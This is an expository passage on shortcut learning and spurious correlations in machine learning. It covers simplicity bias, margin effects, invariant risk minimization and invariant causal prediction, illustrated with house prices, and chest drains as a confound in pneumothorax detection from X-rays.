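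A network needs colour to reach the lowest average error on the pooled images, which is enough to explain the result. The networks relied on colour slightly less than the best rule does. Their test score of 17.1% is what a rule would get if it followed the digit in about one in nine of the cases where digit and colour disagree. Their training score is above 85%, which a general rule based on digit and colour could reach only by luck, so they must also have memorized some individual images.

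Colour is still informative in the test environment. A network retrained there could score 90% by predicting 0 for red and 1 for green, just as a house price model retrained after the fee rate changes can still use the fee.

### Exact labels

The statistical argument depends on the flipped labels. If Arjovsky and colleagues had flipped 10% of them, the digit would have predicted the label with odds of 9 to 1, and the best rule for the pooled data would have followed the digit. With no flips, the digit would determine the label and colour would add nothing. In the dialogue that ends their paper, one character suggests that ordinary training is especially useful when some rule makes no errors. The other has already warned that training favours simple solutions and that spurious correlations are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest.

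Results on Waterbirds, a common benchmark, justified the warning. The bird in each picture determines the label, while the background of land or water only correlates with it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary training reached 70.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The best possible rule ignores the background, so networks must rely on it because of how they learn from a limited number of pictures. Researchers offered several explanations between 2020 and 2023.

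### Simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that standard training tends to find rules based on the simplest useful feature, even when better features are available. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few cuts are needed to separate the classes using that feature. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, six are needed.

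In one experiment, each example had 50 numbers. One was a simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and the other 49 were banded features, each of which fully determined the label. The networks scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, but shuffling all 49 banded features made no difference. When trained without the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%, so they were large enough to use them.

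The researchers then used images that each had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard types of network learned to classify these images perfectly using only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. The digit is easier to learn than the photograph here but harder than colour in the coloured digits, so whether a feature counts as simple depends on the other features in the image.

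At the start of training, increasing the weight on a simple feature raises the scores of positive examples and lowers those of negative ones, so nearly every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For a banded feature the pushes largely cancel, because examples with higher values are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Shah and colleagues proved, for a small network and one artificial data set with a three-band feature, that training soon gives the simple feature a large weight and leaves the banded feature's weight close to its starting value. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a rigorous general definition of this bias towards simple features and established it for networks with a single hidden layer.

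Shah and colleagues hypothesised that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones, but did not test this. Puli and colleagues add that a bias at the start of training doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later.

### Majority and minority examples

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the stable features are as simple to use as the spurious one. A linear boundary on the stable features classifies every example correctly, and the spurious feature agrees with the label only most of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way still used the spurious feature, and the researchers traced this to two properties of the data, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

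Geometric skew has to do with margins. An example's margin is the score in favour of its correct label, and it is negative if the model gets the example wrong. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, a measure of error that equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m when there are two labels. This is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, so training goes on increasing the margins after every example is on the right side. If a linear model trains for long enough on data that a straight cut can separate, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. (The size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.)

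Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a model needs larger weights to fit more examples with the stable features, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual examples. Suppose that colour is the spurious feature and agrees with the label in most of the training set. A model can fit every example with the stable features alone, which takes large weights. It can also put some weight on colour, which fits the majority, and use the stable features only as much as the few remaining examples require. The second solution has smaller weights, so it is closer to the one that training approaches.

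They also proved limits on the weight of the spurious feature. If fitting the minority alone takes weights 4% as large as fitting everything, a spurious feature with values of 1 and −1 gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√0.04 = 0.6. Reversing that feature lowers an example's margin by twice the weight, or at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

One of their experiments used records of people's height, weight and habits to predict obesity. Use of public transport was almost unrelated to obesity in the original records, and a max-margin classifier scored 100% on the test data while giving public transport hardly any weight. The researchers then selected 581 records in which public transport agreed with the label and 10 in which it didn't. A classifier trained on these gave public transport about 15 times as much weight. It scored 99.5% on test records where the two agreed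 and 57.2% where they didn't. The selection created the correlation, so public transport was not a consequence of obesity here, but the argument about margins applies to any feature that agrees with the label in most of the training data.

Statistical skew comes from how training proceeds. Suppose the label and colour are each 1 or −1, the stable feature always equals the label, and colour matches the label in 90% of examples. The max-margin classifier ignores colour. But the first training step counts all examples equally, so it moves the weight on the stable feature in proportion to 1 and the weight on colour in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

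As the margins grow, the errors and the steps shrink, which makes the correction extremely slow. In the exact solution for a measure of error closely related to cross-entropy, the colour weight is about 17% of the stable weight after 1,000 units of training time and still about 8% after a million. A weight of that size never overrides the stable feature in this example, but it can determine the prediction when the stable evidence is weak.

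To isolate this effect in a network, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it didn't. They then duplicated the agreeing versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add nothing new to fit, so they cause no geometric skew. A network trained on the duplicated set was still more vulnerable to changes in the added feature than one trained on the balanced set.

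### Shortcuts and memorized noise

Many researchers blamed this kind of reliance on networks having more weights than training examples, which gives them room to memorize. Puli and colleagues showed that it also happens with fewer weights than examples. They generated 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number equalled the label, 1 or −1. Another was the shortcut, which was 10 or −10 and had the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The other 298 were random noise. A linear model classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data.

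The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but only about 30% of those where it disagreed. Because the shortcut takes values of 10 and −10, a small weight on it produces large margins for the 90% of training examples where it agrees with the label. The shortcut is wrong for the other 100 or so, and the model fits these by memorizing their noise. This is possible because some combination of the 298 noise columns can pick out almost any 100 examples. Cross-entropy leads training towards small weights and large margins, and using the shortcut plus memorized noise takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the stable feature. The memorized noise doesn't help with new examples because their noise is different.

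The researchers also tested this explanation by changing the measure of error. They designed four versions of cross-entropy that penalize a margin for growing beyond a set point, which favours equal margins for all examples. In this data, a model can have equal margins only if it uses the stable feature alone, because using the shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. With one of the new measures, the linear model reached nearly perfect test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the four versions raised accuracy in the worst group from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. This suggests that margins are part of the cause in real networks too, but probably not all of it, because at least 19.5% of the worst group was still misclassified.

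### Larger learning rates

More recent work has confirmed that networks pick up shortcuts even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, and has found that how much they do so depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several types of network at a range of learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. Higher rates consistently led to less reliance on the shortcut. One of their data sets was a version of the coloured digits in which the digit determines the label and colour conflicts with the label in 2.5% of the training images.

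Their explanation starts from the fact that networks usually learn the shortcut first, and at that stage get the conflicting images wrong. Large steps make a network's scores grow quickly, so it soon becomes very confident, and cross-entropy is far higher for a confident mistake than for a low-confidence one. Suppose there are two labels and the network uses only colour, with margins of 1 where colour agrees with the label and −1 where it conflicts. The 2.5% of images that conflict then account for about 10% of the total error. With margins of 5 and −5, they account for about 95%. Training then mostly corrects these mistakes, which requires using the digit. With small steps, the network's confidence grows slowly, so it has time to memorize the few conflicting images one by one while still using colour for the rest.

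As this account predicts, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy closely tracked the highest share of the error that came from conflicting images at any point in training. They say the account is far from a complete explanation.

Puli and colleagues had noticed something similar in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the network has to recognize blond hair and can use gender as a shortcut. Raising the learning rate along with weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, improved accuracy in the worst group by 20 points, to 72.8%. They gave almost the opposite reason, that large steps make training unstable and so stop the margins from growing. Both explanations could be true, since weight decay holds scores down and Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained without it, but neither group compared them directly.

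The 2025 results also revise the pessimistic findings of Shah and colleagues, who tried various learning rates and other settings but couldn't get their networks to use the banded features. In their digit-and-photograph images, the digit never conflicted with the label, so there were no confident mistakes to learn from. That doesn't explain the result of the experiment with the 95% feature, where a single cut does get some examples wrong. A high learning rate is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

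It is even less likely to help with the original coloured digits. Colour conflicts with the label in 15% of those training images, and the digit conflicts with it in 25%, so a network that switched from colour to the digit would make more mistakes in training. Barsbey and colleagues studied only tasks in which the stable feature determines the label.

### When the target is a number

Nearly all of this research concerns classification, whereas a house price is a number. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares classification with predicting a number. The researchers trained one network to name a handwritten digit and another to estimate the angle of a rotated "2". In both tasks, each background colour usually went with a particular range of answers. For unusual combinations of colour and answer, the first network was either right or wrong, with little in between. The second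 network's errors grew smoothly as the true angle moved away from the background's usual range.

Arithmetic gives the same pattern. An estimate that puts a weight of 0.2 on the usual angle for the background and 0.8 on the digit's actual angle is wrong by 4 degrees when the two angles differ by 20 degrees, and by 10 degrees when they differ by 50. Shortcuts in regression (the prediction of numbers) can be harder to notice because small departures from the usual pattern cause only small errors.

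Xu and colleagues found large differences in real data as well. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs was wrong by 4.3 years on average for combinations of race and age with more than 100 training examples, and by 9.8 years for combinations with none. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with race, since ages missing from the training data may be harder to estimate. The researchers' remedy gives more weight to rare combinations and shares information between similar groups. It helped only a little with ages, lowering the overall error from 7.39 to 7.22 years. In a test on predicting how long computer programs take to run, with programming language as the shortcut, it lowered the error from 269 to 243 milliseconds.

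The shortcuts in the real data sets were race, camera, country and programming language. None of them is a consequence of the target, and programming language is partly a cause of running time. So although the study confirms that shortcuts affect regression networks, it provides little evidence about features like the fee.

The argument about margins doesn't carry over directly to predicting prices. Cross-entropy always falls as the score for the right label rises, but squared error is zero when the estimate is exact and rises again if the estimate overshoots. The measures Puli and colleagues designed make classification behave more like this. Simplicity and the shortage of unusual examples can still affect a network that predicts prices.

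### Exact fees and noisy fees

If agents keep almost exactly to their percentage, the statistical reason is sufficient, because size and location can't predict as accurately as the fee. Changing the learning rate or the network type won't help, since any method that minimizes the training error will use the fee.

A noisy consequence of the target should get only part of the weight, equal to its share of the total precision. If a network relies on it more than that, the excess comes from training. This is clearest when other features determine the target completely. Suppose a builder sells new flats at list prices that depend only on the floor plan and the storey, and the agents' fees vary with individual discounts. The fee then adds no information about the list price once the floor plan and the storey are known, and least squares would give it no weight if it had the right measurements from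 the plans and more sales than columns. A network that has to read the plans from drawings might still rely on the fee, because the fee is a single number roughly proportional to the price.

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) studied both situations with a shortcut that was a true consequence of the target. They generated a binary target A and a binary consequence B, and trained small networks to predict A from a point whose position depended on both. In part of the training data, they broke the correlation by setting B independently of A.

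When the evidence for A was complete but intricate, as in the floor plans, larger networks relied on B less than smaller ones did. When the evidence for A was ambiguous, larger networks relied on B more, especially if there were few examples in which B was independent. When the evidence for A was complete and simple, networks trained in the ordinary way relied little on B until independent examples fell to about 1% of the data. This reliance is weaker than Nagarajan and colleagues' theory suggests, perhaps because points in a plane have no extra columns of noise for a network to memorize.

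These experiments used small networks and artificial data, but if the pattern holds more widely, it is reasonable to try a larger network for the builder's flats. For ordinary resales, where the view and the bargaining aren't recorded, a larger network would probably rely more on the fee.

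## Finding the consequence by comparing environments

Ordinary training pools the two training environments of the coloured digits, so it discards the information that colour matches the label more often in one than in the other. Some methods keep the environments separate and look for features whose relationship to the label changes between them, because a rule that depends on such a feature is likely to fail in some other environment.

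### Three regressions

In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause X₁ has variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and the consequence X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have different values of σ², 10 and 20, but the same equation for X₂.

With a single feature, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of the feature and the target divided by the variance of the feature. For X₁, both quantities are σ², so the coefficient is 1. For X₂, the covariance equals the variance of Y, which is 2σ², and the variance of X₂ is 2σ² + 1, so the coefficient is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1).

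With both features, each feature's weight is again its share of the total precision, which is 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂.

| Features used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. The weight on X₂ changes even though the mechanism from Y to X₂ stays the same. X₂ is equally accurate in both environments, but X₁ predicts Y less accurately when σ² is 20, so the best rule gives X₂ more weight there.

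A weight that changes between environments is a warning sign, but the change may do little harm in itself. The two-feature rule fitted at σ² = 10 has an error of 0.99 at σ² = 20, barely above the best possible 0.95 and far below the 20 that X₁ alone gives. Dropping X₂ therefore raises the error greatly here, and it helps only if the model may be used in a very different environment. One such environment has a small σ². Least squares on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 15/16, and this rule has a larger error than X₁ alone once σ² falls below about 0.88. The equation for X₂ may also change, and the rule's error then has no upper limit.

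Minimizing the worst-case error over the two environments would not remove X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, and a model that minimizes any such average puts between 0.91 and 0.95 of its weight on X₂.

### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. It relies on the fact that the distribution of the target, given all its direct causes, is the same in every environment that leaves the target's own equation alone. The procedure has three steps:

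1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether a single regression fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the differences between true and predicted values).
3. Report the features that belong to every set that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, no feature outside it can belong to every passing set. So the procedure has at least a 95% chance of reporting only direct causes, though it may miss some of them.

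To apply the steps to the fee example, suppose that agents charge 5.5% in one market and 4.5% in another. The noise is still 60 in the price and 1 in the fee. The estimate m from size and location averages 400 in the 5.5% market and 300 in the 4.5% market, with a standard deviation of 80 in both.

| Features used | Best rule at 5.5% | Best rule at 4.5% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 300 | 100 and 100 |
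| m | m | m | 60 and 60 |
| Fee (F) | 13 + 17.6F | 14 + 21.2F | 18 and 22 |
| m and fee | 0.08m + 16.7F | 0.12m + 19.5F | 17 and 21 |

With enough sales, only m passes, so the procedure reports it as a cause. Both sets that include the fee fail because their coefficients depend on the local rate.

If the two markets had the same mix of houses, the average price and its spread would also match, and the empty set would pass. The procedure would then report no causes, because the empty set has no members. Peters and colleagues point out that a change to a consequence of the target shows only that the consequence is not a cause. That is still enough for a valuation service, which can discard the two sets that include the fee and use m, the better of the two that pass.

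### One rate in all the data

Now suppose that agents in both markets charge exactly 5.5%. Dividing the fee by 0.055 gives every price without error, whatever the mix of houses, so the fee passes the test. The estimate m also passes. Because the fee alone and m alone have no feature in common, the procedure returns no causes. A method that selects the most accurate stable rule would use the fee.

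These records contain no evidence against that choice, and records from a hundred more markets at 5.5% would not provide any. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) calls generalization to new distributions unsolvable without assumptions about the task. The missing assumption here is that rates may change.

Even when the rate is the same everywhere, comparing markets can reveal a noisy fee as a consequence if prices are less predictable in some markets than in others. The fee's weight then differs between markets. It is 0.92 with σ = 60 and 0.73 with σ = 30. The weight of X₂ in the three-variable system changes for the same reason. If both the rate and the noise are the same everywhere, the best rule that uses the fee is also the same everywhere, and again there is no reason in the data to drop the fee.

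### Where environments come from

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) suggests countries and blocks of time as natural choices of environment. Sales before and after the reform would work well for a German region, but American sales before and after August 2024 would not, because the average rate hardly changed.

A developer can split a single pool of records into environments by a recorded variable, but splitting it at random is no use. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the variable is neither the target nor a consequence of it. For houses, the developer could split by year of construction but not by the size of the fee. A high-fee group would contain many houses that sold for more than expected for their size and location, and a low-fee group would contain many that sold for less. The regression on m would then differ between the groups, and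 the test could reject the true cause.

In 100 simulated settings, Peters and colleagues found that the procedure kept the rate of false reports to the chosen 5%, while every other method they tried reached 40% or more in some settings. In a test on yeast, one environment was 160 normal samples and the other was 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. Bühlmann reports that the procedure found only eight significant causal links among 6,170 genes, and that experiments held back for checking confirmed six of them as strong effects.

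Testing every set soon becomes impractical, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the features first with an ordinary regression. The test also requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, which is a harder problem. If houses are less predictable in one city than in another, m fails the test along with everything else.

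The three-variable system also breaks this condition, and the result is worse. The procedure rejects X₁ because its residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It should also reject X₂, but the two coefficients for X₂, 0.952 and 0.976, are so close that a test with 200 cases from each environment would usually not detect the difference. The procedure would then report X₂, the consequence, as a cause.

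### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates changes in the target's noise and also works on images, where no single pixel causes anything. Their method, invariant risk minimization, trains a network to compute new features, together called a representation, rather than choosing among recorded ones. It requires the same final rule, applied to these features, to be optimal in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, it looks for the one with the lowest total error.

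Checking the condition exactly would require fitting a new final rule in each environment at every step of training. The practical version replaces it with a penalty. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast each environment's error would change if w moved slightly. If the slope is not zero, a larger or smaller output would suit that environment better. Training then minimizes this sum over the environments:

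error + λ × (slope of the error at w = 1)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the three-variable system, the pooled rule gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. Its slope is about 0.59 at σ² = 10, where the predictions are slightly too large, and −0.59 at σ² = 20, where they are slightly too small. The slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not change the rule. Squaring the slopes before adding them keeps them from canceling.

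For a general rule aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is

−2 × {σ² × [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] − b²}

The term in square brackets is the same in both environments but σ² is not, so the slope can be zero in both only if that term and b² are both zero. Then b = 0, which leaves a(1 − a) = 0. The penalty is therefore zero for only two rules, X₁ and the rule that always predicts zero, and X₁ has the lower error.

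The penalty has to be very strong to favor X₁ alone. The pooled rule's errors add up to about 1.9 and those of X₁ to 30, so λ must exceed 41 before X₁ beats even the pooled rule. At λ = 10,000, the best compromise still gives X₂ a weight of roughly 0.1.

In the coloured digits, colour justifies 80% confidence in the label in one training environment and 90% in the other, whereas the digit justifies 75% in both. Networks trained with the penalty scored 66.9% on the test images, against 17.1% for ordinary training. Their training accuracy was 70.8%, about 17 points lower than with ordinary training. They still scored lower on the test than networks given only grey images, so the penalty had not removed all reliance on colour.

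Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee for linear models. If the data have d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, a rule that is optimal in roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments is optimal in all environments. With d = 20 and r = 10, that means about 12 environments. They found two were often enough in practice. They could not extend the proof to non-linear models such as neural networks.

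### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the linear version succeeds. They studied a two-valued target with some features whose relation to it is fixed and others whose relation varies between environments. The method finds the right rule if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, some rule that uses the varying features meets the condition and has a lower error than the right rule, so the method selects it.

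For example, suppose that the records list the two agents' fees separately. In one market the seller's agent gets 3% of the price and the buyer's agent gets 2.5%, and in another the shares are reversed. Each fee has a different relation to the price in the two markets, but the fees add up to 5.5% of the price in both. A method that selects rules that are stable across these markets will therefore accept the sum. In a third market, where each agent gets 3%, the sum is 6% of the price, so dividing it by 0.055 gives a price estimate that is 9% too high.

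Adding the third market to the training data solves the problem, because no weighted sum of the two fees has the same relation to the price in all three. In general, each varying feature adds a way to balance the differences between environments, and each new environment removes one. A researcher may have pictures with thousands of varying features but from only five hospitals.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more discouraging result by constructing a rule that ignores the varying features on nearly all inputs like those in training and uses them on all others. The rule's penalty is close to zero, so it appears to succeed. But in an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations reverse, it can be wrong on about 97% of cases. The same constructions defeat several later variants of the method.

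This proves that such a rule exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. The networks in the coloured-digit experiment evidently found something better. Even so, a low penalty on the training environments doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped using the consequence.

### Equal errors

Some variants that Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss penalize differences in error between environments, on the reasoning that a rule based on stable features should do equally well everywhere. This holds for the two housing markets, where m has a typical error of 60 in both, but not when the target's own noise differs between environments.

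In the three-variable system, the average squared error of the rule aX₁ + bX₂ is

σ² × [(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

The error is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket is zero, which requires both squares to be zero, so b = 1 and a = 0. The only linear rule with equal errors therefore predicts Y by X₂, and its error is 1 in both environments. A strong enough penalty would discard the cause and keep the consequence, and the resulting rule would do worse than ordinary least squares if something later replaced the equation for X₂.

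We could fix this by subtracting from each environment's error the amount that even the best rule based on the causes would make. For X₁, that would leave zero in both environments. But this amount is usually unknown, and estimating it requires knowing which features are the causes.

### When the target's frequency changes

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the frequencies of the two target values are the same in every environment. Even a consequence of the target can then count as an invariant feature, provided that the mechanism producing it never changes. If the frequencies change, the consequence no longer counts as invariant.

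Suppose that in every clinic, a symptom appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, 89% of those with the symptom have the disease. In a general practice where a tenth are ill, 47% do. No single prediction from the symptom is optimal in both places, so invariant risk minimization classifies the symptom as unstable, even though the two places differ only in the share of patients who are ill.

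Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that different causal structures require different kinds of invariance. One of their examples is a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease, the lighting and the camera all affect the photograph. In this structure, the distribution of the features given the target should be held constant across environments. The symptom meets this condition because it appears in 80% of ill patients everywhere. If the agent's rate changes, the fee does not meet it, because houses with the same price then have different fees.

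The reversed test fails for causes. Among houses that sell for 400, the typical floor area depends on what kinds of houses a market has, even if floor area adds the same amount to the price everywhere. A method that requires houses at the same price to have similar features in every market would therefore discard floor area. To choose between the two tests, a developer must already know which features are causes and which are consequences, and that is much of what the developer hoped to learn from the comparison.

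### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2022, researchers had compared many of these methods on data from real changes of setting. Wang and Veitch report that each method helps in some situations, but none consistently beats ordinary training. They attribute this to a mismatch between method and causal structure.

Another likely reason is that invariance is designed for the worst case, which may not occur in a benchmark. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant rule has the lowest worst-case error, including for non-linear models. Roughly, for every environment where the model might be used, there must be a matching one in which the remaining features add no information. For the fee, that would be a market with the same houses and prices but a flat charge.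 If the model may be used in such a market, m is the safest choice, but if rates will always stay between 5% and 6%, the old model does better with the fee on a house of 400.

Anchor regression, which Bühlmann describes, allows for something in between. It splits the prediction errors into a part that varies with the environment and a part that doesn't, and multiplies the squared size of the varying part by a chosen number γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ protects against larger shifts than those in the training data. The guarantee covers shifts that add something to a variable, such as a fixed surcharge on every fee, but not a new percentage, which changes the equation itself.

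These limits don't depend on model size, so they apply equally to the larger networks of 2025 and 2026. Barsbey and colleagues (2025) propose higher learning rates, and Xu and colleagues (2026) propose giving extra weight to rare combinations. Both remedies depend on cases in which the shortcut and the target disagree, and records with an exact fee at one rate contain no such cases.

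## Chest drains and the detection of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or completely collapses. It may follow an injury or a medical procedure, or have no obvious trigger, and it can be fatal if doctors don't recognise it quickly. The usual test is a chest X-ray. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), the air typically appears as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung, without the markings that blood vessels leave elsewhere.

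One treatment for a collapsed lung is a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube that a doctor inserts through the chest wall to let out the trapped air. The tube is clearly visible on later X-rays. Hospital archives contain many of these X-rays, so a network trained on them can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

### Anatomy and hospital practice

The causal diagram has two branches:

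pneumothorax → black region along the lung edge

pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain

The drain and the black region are both consequences of the pneumothorax. A developer who removes the fee from a house price model still has size and location, which are causes of the price. An X-ray shows few causes of a pneumothorax, so a network that ignored every consequence would have almost no information to use. The choice between the drain and the black region therefore has to depend on how stable their mechanisms are.

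The black region appears because air looks darker than tissue on an X-ray in any hospital, but whether there is a drain depends on the doctors' decisions. For a pneumothorax with no outside cause, *Clamping of chest drain before removal in spontaneous pneumothorax* lists breathlessness, collapse on both sides, a dangerous build-up of pressure and a failed attempt to draw off the air with a needle as reasons to insert one. Doctors remove the drain once the lung has fully expanded and no more air is leaking. A patient may therefore have X-rays that show a pneumothorax without a drain, then both, then a drain without a visible pneumothorax. Doctors also use drains to remove infected fluid or fluid caused by cancer, as *Chest Drain Size* describes, so some drains have nothing to do with a collapsed lung.

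British guidance from 2010, summarised in *Pneumothorax management*, recommended removing the air if the pneumothorax was large or caused symptoms, first with a needle and then, if that failed, with a drain. The *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease*, published in July 2023, says doctors can consider simply monitoring adults with few or no symptoms and no underlying lung disease, regardless of the size of the pneumothorax. In a trial reviewed in *Bedside to bench and back again*, about 85% of patients managed this way never needed a procedure. *Conservative Management in Traumatic Pneumothoraces in the Emergency Department* (CoMiTED) describes a British trial, with a target of 750 patients, to test whether doctors can also treat collapsed lungs after injuries without inserting a drain straight away.

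A change in treatment can make a trained network badly underestimate the odds of a pneumothorax in patients without a drain. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found chest drains in 74.9% of a Munich hospital's images with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of its images without a pneumothorax. With those frequencies, the presence of a drain multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by about 5.9, and its absence multiplies them by 0.29. If more cautious treatment lowered the first figure to 30% and left the second unchanged, the multipliers would become 2.4 and 0.80. A network trained under the old practice would still multiply the odds for a patient without a drain by 0.29 instead of 0.80.

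The black region is stable but can be hard to see. Rueckel and colleagues studied X-rays of patients lying on their backs, which are harder to interpret. Their best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.966 for gaps wider than 2 cm but 0.877 for pneumothoraces of all sizes. A drain looks much the same whatever the size of the gap, so using it can reduce a model's training error.

### How a radiologist found the problem

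Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) exposed the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network that reproduced the well-known CheXNet system and was trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the images the network had got wrong and noticed that many of the X-rays with missed pneumothoraces showed no drain.

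The collection had no labels for drains, so the radiologist labelled all the pneumothorax images in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

Because drained cases outnumber undrained ones four to one, the overall score mostly reflects the network's performance on treated patients. Labelling drains in advance would also have exposed the gap, but somebody would have had to suspect drains first. In an error review, the reviewer only has to recognise what the mistakes have in common, though a rare subgroup can easily be missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, grouping the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features,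 without using the drain labels, and comparing the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many. A person still had to look at the groups to work out what distinguished them, and the method was less successful on a collection of bone X-rays.

Untreated patients are the ones who stand to benefit from a detector. A pneumothorax with a drain is usually harmless because doctors have already found it and are treating it, whereas an untreated one can kill. At the Munich hospital, images with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. Software could move urgent images to the front of the queue, but a detector that relied on drains would move treated patients forward and leave some untreated ones waiting.

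Software can also look for cases that radiologists have missed. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), Graf, Sitek and colleagues searched 20,000 X-ray studies for images that appeared to show a pneumothorax that the written report did not mention. They excluded every image with a drain, because a drain is inserted only after somebody has found the problem and so cannot help to detect a missed case. The search flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed that nine contained a missed pneumothorax.

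### The same gap in other data

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, using networks trained on CheXpert, another large public collection. Two data science students labelled the drains. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 controls without one. None of the controls had a drain. The AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did.

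These networks had trained on 24,000 images. Networks trained on 4,000 scored lower, but the gap between drained and undrained cases was similar, at 10 points instead of 8. When the researchers tested the networks on CXR14, the gap was about 16 points with the larger training set and 17 with the smaller one. More images from the same source made little difference to the gap, as one would expect if they contain the same relation between drains and disease.

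Other studies that separated the cases by drain found gaps of varying size:

| Study and model | AUROC, cases with drains | AUROC, cases without drains |
|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, copy of CheXNet | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Graf and colleagues, CheXNet | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Graf and colleagues, their own combined model | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, earlier algorithm | 0.77 | 0.60 |
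| Rueckel and colleagues, final algorithm | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, tested on CXR14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

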